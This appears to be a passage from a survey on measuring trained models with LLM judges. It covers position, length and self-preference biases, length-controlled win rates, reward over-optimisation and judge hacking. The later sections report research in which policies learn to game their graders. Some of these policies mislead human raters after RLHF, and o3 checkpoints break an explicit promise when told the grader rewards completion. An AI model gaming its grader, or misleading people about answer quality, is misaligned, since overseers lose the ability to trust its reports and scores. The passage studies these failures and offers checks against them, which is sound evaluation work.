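The closeness of the pairs probably explains much of the rest. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini's verdict stayed the same after a swap on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. The *Guardian* summaries were nearly paraphrases of one another, so most of those pairs were close. Neither study tested the 2026 judges on such summaries, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

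These results fit the summary study's proposal that a judge chooses by position when it has to pick a winner but can hardly tell the answers apart. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) provides some further support. When five judges saw 50 pairs of identical answers and could call a tie, the shares of verdicts for the first and second answer differed by at most 4 percentage points.

Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little damage when the aim is to rank many texts. Gemma-3-4B, a small judge, kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. This is less reassuring when comparing a trained model with its SFT version, because their answers are often close in quality and the judge may flip on many of the comparisons that determine the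 win rate.

### What it costs to remove order bias

Judging both orders doubles the number of judgments. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show what the second order adds. In their model, the log-odds that the judge picks an answer are

- preference + position effect, when the answer comes first
- preference − position effect, when it comes second

Suppose a judge gives the trained model's answer an 80% probability of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Their average, 0.69, is the judge's preference with the position effect removed, and corresponds to a probability of 67%. Half their difference, also 0.69, is the position effect. Testing only the first order would have given 80%, and we couldn't have told how much of that came from position. Most judges return a verdict instead of a probability, so the position effect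 can be measured only over many questions.

Judging each pair in both orders adds little cost with typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. A typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much as a typical 2026 judge, so two judgments from it still cost much less than one from an ordinary judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models and found order bias in all of them, with swaps changing 8 to 24 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders removed the bias and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

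Judging each pair in both orders stops order from favouring a model, but the two verdicts on a pair can still conflict. In the summary study, adding an "equal" option often made the judges less consistent. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's verdict changed with the order on 27% of pairs when it had to pick a winner, and on 39% when it could also answer "equal". The share of pairs where it picked a different winner in each order fell from 27% to 13%, but on another 26% it picked a winner in one order and answered "equal" in the other.

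The option to answer "equal" worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of both summaries, which the researchers call reflection. The judge then compared the summaries separately on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency, and could answer "equal" on each. Compared with judging each criterion with neither the analysis nor the option, this reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

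That baseline exaggerates the remedy's benefit, because splitting the judgment into criteria had itself raised disagreement in seven of eight settings. In the published figures, disagreement was 21% to 66% lower than with the plain forced choice in seven settings, but rose from 28% to 36% in the other.

Besides requiring extra text, this method produces a consistent winner on only 9% to 29% of questions, compared with 47% to 76% for the plain forced choice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues require 153 pairs with a winner to detect a 60% win rate. Collecting that many would take about 520 to 1,700 questions with this method and 200 to 330 with the plain one.

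The summary study also did not use human labels, so the judges became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Most of the remaining disagreement was about informativeness, with a median of 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. For question answering, informativeness usually matters more than fluency.

### Length

In the same study, the judges compared the first drafts, before the researchers equalised their lengths. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, and winners were about 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. The researchers then set a target of a tenth of the article's length. A script counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model that wrote it, up to 100 times, until it was within 10% of the target. After these revisions, the longer summary won 57%.

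Cutting a summary also removes content, so this does not prove that the judges reward length itself. Padding makes an answer longer without adding anything useful, so experiments with it can separate the effect of length from that of content. Soumik had five judges compare 50 answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. The score in the table is the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference. The last column shows a similar test of markdown, the codes that produce headings, bold text and lists.

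| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of these judges favoured padded answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a slight bias against them. When Soumik cut answers short instead of padding them, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

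Newer judges are more likely to penalise padding. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. The 2026 judges typically chose the clearer answer 97% of the time, but only 85% of the time when it was padded. The same padding raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure from 86% to 95%. Padding the less clear answer hardly affected the 2026 judges' choices, so a test that pads only worse answers would miss this penalty.

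This dislike may not be a bias, since padding makes an answer slower to read. The instructions are also ambiguous. Lukassen and colleagues' prompt, taken from an earlier benchmark, tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail but to ignore length.

A judge can therefore penalize padding and still usually choose the longer of two ordinary answers, because the longer one often contains more information. Norman and colleagues' near-zero correlation between length and verdict is also compatible with this, since the penalty for padding and the reward for detail may cancel out. A single measure of "length bias" does not show how length will affect a particular trained model's win rate.

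### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers can also correct for length after the judging. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. The original AlpacaEval score was easy to manipulate by changing the length of the answers. The benchmark's fixed opponent, a version of GPT-4, scored 50% against itself by definition, but its score rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it asked for concise answers.

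Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / *s*) + question term

- The model term is the part of the advantage that does not depend on length.
- The length difference is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the opponent's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences.
- The function tanh levels off, because each further increase in length should matter less. It is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and never more than 1.
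- φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length.
- The question term allows for some questions being harder for the opponent than others.

The researchers then set the length term to zero, turn each question's remaining log-odds back into a probability, and average the probabilities. Suppose the log-odds on a question are 0.8, which is a 69% chance of winning, and the length term contributes 0.5. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.3 and the chance is 57%.

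With this correction, the score of the GPT-4 version ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with so few models, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A developer can exploit the length correction by truncating every answer that would lose, because the regression then attributes the losses to length. With GPT-4's answers, this raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

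For the full method, Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from a leaderboard of more than 120 models. A researcher with one trained model and a private test set cannot do this, but could leave out the question term or use a simpler correction, the length-balanced win rate. This is the average of the trained model's win rate on questions where its answer is longer and its win rate on questions where its answer is shorter.

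Suppose the trained model in the opening example, with 120 wins on 200 questions, wrote the longer answer 150 times and won 96 of those comparisons (64%). On the other 50 questions it won 24 (48%). The length-balanced win rate is 56%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 64%, compared with an uncorrected 60% and an interval of 53% to 67%. The correction lowers the estimate, and it widens the interval because half of the result now depends on only 50 questions.

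### When longer answers are better

The main objection to length control is that it can discount a real improvement. If training teaches a model to include a relevant fact that it used to omit, the answer becomes both better and longer, but the regression treats that fact the same as padding of equal length. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, for example, the main trained model made 23% more supported claims than the base model, and a length correction might remove some of the credit for them.

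Dubois and colleagues explicitly assume that the user wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. This assumption suits a leaderboard whose entrants might add words to gain rank, but it works less well for a training experiment in which completeness was one of the aims.

The length correction is also uncertain when the trained model almost always writes more than its opponent. Few comparisons are then at equal length, so the corrected win rate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating length to the judge's preference. If every answer were about twice as long as the opponent's, we could not tell from the verdicts whether length helped or hurt the model.

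For these reasons, the uncorrected and length-controlled win rates are more informative together than either is alone. If the two rates differ a lot, the next step is to examine what the extra words contain, for example by counting supported claims or having people read a sample. Another option is to give both models the same word limit, which avoids the regression but tests them under a limit that real users may not impose.

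Length is a particular concern after reinforcement learning because the reward may have the same bias as the judge. Lukassen and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that reward models, like judges, favour longer responses. A policy trained on such a reward can learn to write longer answers, which a judge with the same bias will then rate as better. Even when the reward ignores length, GRPO can lengthen answers because it divides each answer's loss by the answer's length.

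The AlpacaEval leaderboard fits this account. The models that lost the most places after length control were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or similar methods. One of them, based on Mistral, wrote answers about 28% longer than the opponent's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the opponent's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and overtook the Mistral-based model. However, the leaderboard does not include the open models before their preference training, so it cannot prove that the training made their answers longer.

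Training can also shorten answers, as it did for He and colleagues' mathematics model. If the judge is biased toward long answers, the uncorrected win rate then understates the improvement.

### Answers from the judge itself

A judge may also favour its own answers. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Dubois and colleagues had several models judge the same answers. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, while a GPT-4 judge gave them 32.7%. But Mistral Large also gave three other models 4 to 10 points more than the GPT-4 judge did, so only part of the 13-point difference can be self-preference.

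To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the win rate that a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate that three unrelated models give the same answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model 52.3% of the time. The three unrelated models preferred them 54.5% of the time, so there was no sign of self-preference.

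By this measure, self-preference was 41.7 points in a judge with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points in one with 14 billion. The first figure probably reflects poor judgment more than favouritism. The smaller judge was comparing its own answers with those of a 70-billion-parameter model, which a good judge would nearly always prefer. If the three other judges gave the small model 8% of the wins and it chose at random, it would give itself 50% and appear to have a self-preference of 42 points.

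Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs in both orders. Its self-preference is

share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times − the same share for a designated answer in pairs written by other models

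LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, at −23 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them, so the direction of this bias has to be measured for each judge.

The second term removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They intend it to cancel general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. But either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so on average the term equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that both likes and writes long answers will still appear to prefer its own answers. "Equal quality" also means equal in the opinion of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three experts who grouped deliberately hard cases by quality agreed with the two models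 on 79.8% of pairs.

Whether the judge recognises its own writing or simply likes its style matters little for a win rate, because both favour the same answers. Chen and colleagues found that style plays a large part in self-preference. When another model rewrote both answers in one style, the self-preference of a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting needs an extra model call for every answer and can add or remove facts.

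Yang and colleagues instead had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these won. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased judges, but each judgment cost more. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help.

### A small model trained on the judge's data

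The small model rarely judges itself, so direct self-preference mostly matters when the judge is also the opponent. A more common risk is that a model from the judge's family wrote the training data. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a small model on a large model's answers, apply reinforcement learning, and then use the same large model as the judge. The small model may have learned the large model's style, which could raise its win rate with that judge.

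Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025). Yang and colleagues cite it as a bias towards particular model families, but their own experiment does not separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from related models. Chen and colleagues report that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Shared data probably made the two models' answers more alike, so that neither judge had a more familiar option. By the same reasoning, a policy trained on the judge's answers should gain an advantage over an opponent that was not, though neither study measured its size.

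If the trained model and its SFT version both learned from the judge's data, part of the advantage this gives them cancels out when they are compared with each other. The trained model keeps that advantage against the original model or a competitor trained on other data.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that supplied neither the training data nor the opponent, though this may rule out the best available judge. Using two judges from different families shows whether the result depends on the choice of judge, but a gap between their results does not prove leakage, because judges differ in other ways.

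A control model makes the comparison between judges more informative. Suppose the trained model has a win rate of 62% under the related judge and 54% under an unrelated one. A second small model, trained in the same way on data from neither judge's family, has win rates of 57% and 56%. The gap between judges is 8 points for the first model and 1 point for the second, which suggests that shared data adds about 7 points to the first model's win rate under the related judge. The control requires another training run, or several if results vary much between seeds.

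### Tone, citations and formatting

Emotional tone affected the 2026 judges more than anything else Lukassen and colleagues tested. The judges typically chose the better of two answers 97% of the time, but only 30% after a rewrite made the better one sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. A policy that learns a warmer or more dramatic voice could lose comparisons without becoming less accurate.

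Judges' reactions to citations have reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured answers with an invented citation, but the 2026 judges penalised them. These judges' accuracy fell from 67% to 31% when the citation was in the better answer and rose to 89% when it was in the worse one. It may be right to penalise invented citations, and the study did not test real ones. A researcher who rewards a policy for citing sources should check how the judge treats real citations.

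Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown to answers with the same content but no markdown. On 30 of these pairs, those four judges preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people preferred it 57% of the time on average. Removing markdown from both answers before judging takes almost no effort, but it also removes lists and headings that may help readers.

Telling the judge to ignore such features takes less work but is unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues already told judges in their prompt to ignore length, and Zhao and colleagues' strictest instructions made GPT-5.5 call nearly everything a tie.

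Soumik also tested a combined remedy in which the judge reasons step by step, scores five criteria and sees the two answers in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, the result is a tie. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Part of the improvement may come from the extra ties, since a tie counts as agreement when people also called one. The method needs two calls per comparison and longer outputs, so it is worth testing first on a sample that people have labelled.

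## When training has learned to please the judge

The biases described so far can distort a win rate even when training didn't use a judge. Training on a judge's scores increases this risk, because it makes the model more likely to produce whatever scores well, including answers the judge overrates. Over-optimisation means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

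### Why an accurate judge can fail

Suppose 30% of a starting model's answers are right, and the judge scores them 0.8. Nearly all the wrong answers score 0.2, but one in every 10,000 answers is wrong and has a feature that makes the judge score it 1.0. A researcher who checks the judge on 200 of the model's answers has a 98% chance of seeing no overrated answers and concluding that the judge always ranks right answers above wrong ones.

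In the earlier formula for the policy that best satisfies the training objective, a lower β means stronger optimisation. For this example, the formula gives:

| KL penalty weight β | Judge's average score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.38 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.025 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 12% |

As optimisation gets stronger, the answers first get much better and are then ruined, but the judge's average score keeps rising. Real training can reinforce an overrated answer only after sampling it, but a run with 1,000 rollouts per step would sample one about every ten steps.

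If the judges used in training and in the final test overrate the same answers, a policy that learns to exploit the first also learns to exploit the second, even if they are different models.

This is why a judge's accuracy on stored answers is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure reward models on a fixed set of answers, while training applies them only to the current policy's answers. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test set tended to improve the policy less. Accuracy on prompts from the training set was a better guide. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores predict best-of-*n* results well, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same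 model lineage.

### The law of over-optimisation

Tracking true quality during a run would take human ratings at many checkpoints. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between 90,000 pairs of answers. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on the smaller models' scores.

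With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward closely followed

true reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The curve's slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the true reward peaks where *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4. Reward is measured relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of the true score.

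| *d* | KL divergence, in nats | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The score used in training kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to *d*, so it did not show that the true reward had passed its peak. Larger reward models had a lower β, and a small change in β moves the peak a long way. At β = 0.3, the true reward would reach a peak of 3.1 at 106 nats, instead of 1.8 at 20 nats.

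A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the true reward at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The same curve also describes win rates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimization and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates to measure true quality. The formula fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in *d* did about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

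How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. A researcher should therefore let *K* grow with log *M*. Leaving constants aside, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%. Their experiments fitted this form well, but they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

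### Judges that agree equally well but train differently

Gao and colleagues' reward models output a number directly. A language model that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated gpt-oss-120b as the true judge and trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these models scored immediately and others reasoned first. Each Qwen3 judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

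Most policies trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned that judge's top score of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. None of the four KL penalty weights that the researchers tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented it either.

The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, alongside the outcome of training. Agreement is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect.

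| Training judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 86.0 | Low |

How often a judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b did not predict how well the policies trained with it scored. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, yet its policies scored far higher. Another reasoning judge agreed about as often as the 4-billion-parameter one, but its policies scored poorly.

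One 8-billion-parameter policy learned outputs that mislead larger judges too. It scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of the public Arena-Hard benchmark, but the high score did not mean its answers were better. A high score from a larger judge therefore does not rule out over-optimisation.

### Rising scores on questions with known answers

Gao et al. and Liu et al. both treated a model's scores as the truth. Arithmetic problems have an answer key, so we can check directly whether a judge's approval tracks correctness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with a judge's opinion as the only reward. The judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer. The table shows the smaller policy's results on 200 separate problems, before training and after 150 steps.

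| Training judge | Answers the judge accepts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but accuracy never improved. Within a model family, the larger judge was harder to mislead, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely in how easily they were misled. The errors were typically ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution to a word problem that was correct until the last line, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

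To find out how much of this came from the judges, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy, so it could learn from these problems. The smaller policy showed no clear gain, so the best judge may not have caused its flat accuracy. The weaker judges did cause the sharp falls, since training with the answer key produced no such fall.

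*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same pattern in policies that had little opportunity to reason. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Rewarding exact matches with the answer key did not cause this inflation.

### When the criteria are at fault

A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still reward worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from errors by the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using a judge that marked answers against each item of a written rubric. Three larger models from different families checked the marks but were not used in training.

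When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical items early in training and 65% later. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But even the policy trained with the stronger judge beat the untrained model only when the judges had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

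*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this to adding up points, which lets a policy miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy advice. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on its medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

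Cutting the answers by 42% left the physician score about the same, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss.

### Following the grader

In these experiments, the policy may have learned only habits that score well. A more capable model could also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. A win rate can't distinguish such a model from one that tries to help the user, because both give the same answers whenever the grader's preferences match the user's.

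Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They took checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

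| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, later checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences more often on neutral matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The evidence comes from one run of a large model on mostly short coding tasks, so it does not show that models of up to 8 billion parameters behave this way. But it is a reason to test trained models in settings where pleasing the grader and helping the user require different answers.

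### Checks for a policy fitted to its judge

The most direct check is to score the policy with a second judge that wasn't used in training and comes from a different model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, alongside the training judge. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges would only shift one curve up or down, so it can't explain one score rising while the other falls.

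An outside judge can miss errors that it shares with the training judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Suppose training lowers true quality by 2 points but makes answers longer, which adds 5 points to both judges' scores. Another habit adds 3 points to the training judge's score only. The training judge's score then rises by 6 points and the outside judge's by 3, although the answers got worse.

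Wang's results suggest that such shared errors are common. Some of the wrong answers that misled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges also misled a Llama judge, but most of those that misled the smallest Qwen judge did not. Training against a better judge may therefore leave errors that are harder for any judge to detect.

The outside judge should also be unrelated to the source of the training judge's data. Liu and colleagues' training judges were Qwen models, but they were trained on verdicts from gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1, which gave a high benchmark score to one of the policies trained with these judges, comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b.

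Outside judges may also contradict each other. When two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answer 1% of the time and the other 90%. If the researchers had used only one judge, they would have reached a confident conclusion that the other judge's results contradict.

Plotting the outside judge's score against the KL divergence at each checkpoint shows when further training stops helping. If the score peaks at 20 nats and the run ended at 60, an earlier checkpoint is probably better than the last one. The training score can't show this. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint, even in runs where the outside judges' score peaked midway.

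No single KL divergence is safe for every run. Wang recorded the KL divergence at which a judge's acceptance of wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. It was 5 to 7 nats for the smaller policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and about 14 to 16 nats for the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL divergence. If the policy also misleads the outside judge, the curve on the plot may never turn down.

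Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure is how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

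Researchers should report accuracy on questions with an answer key beside the win rate, because no judge can inflate it. A rising win rate with flat accuracy suggests that only the style improved, and falling accuracy is a stronger warning. Accuracy should be measured on separate questions, with the same sampling settings before and after training. In one of Wang's settings, accuracy at a temperature of 1 rose by 23 points in 50 steps, while accuracy with randomness turned off rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy give its usual answer more consistently, which a lower temperature would also have done.

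Accuracy on questions with an answer key doesn't show whether a model's answers to open-ended questions have got worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model whose physician score fell by more than half lost only 2.6 points on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

People should therefore also read a sample of the answers, especially when a small model suddenly beats much larger ones. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 of their high-scoring policy's outputs and discovered what it had learned. Readers are good at spotting strange or useless answers, but much less reliable at catching plausible errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether answers about long passages were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was no better at the task, but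 the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1%.

Readers therefore need enough time and access to the facts, and they should compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. They can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no answer with that fault.
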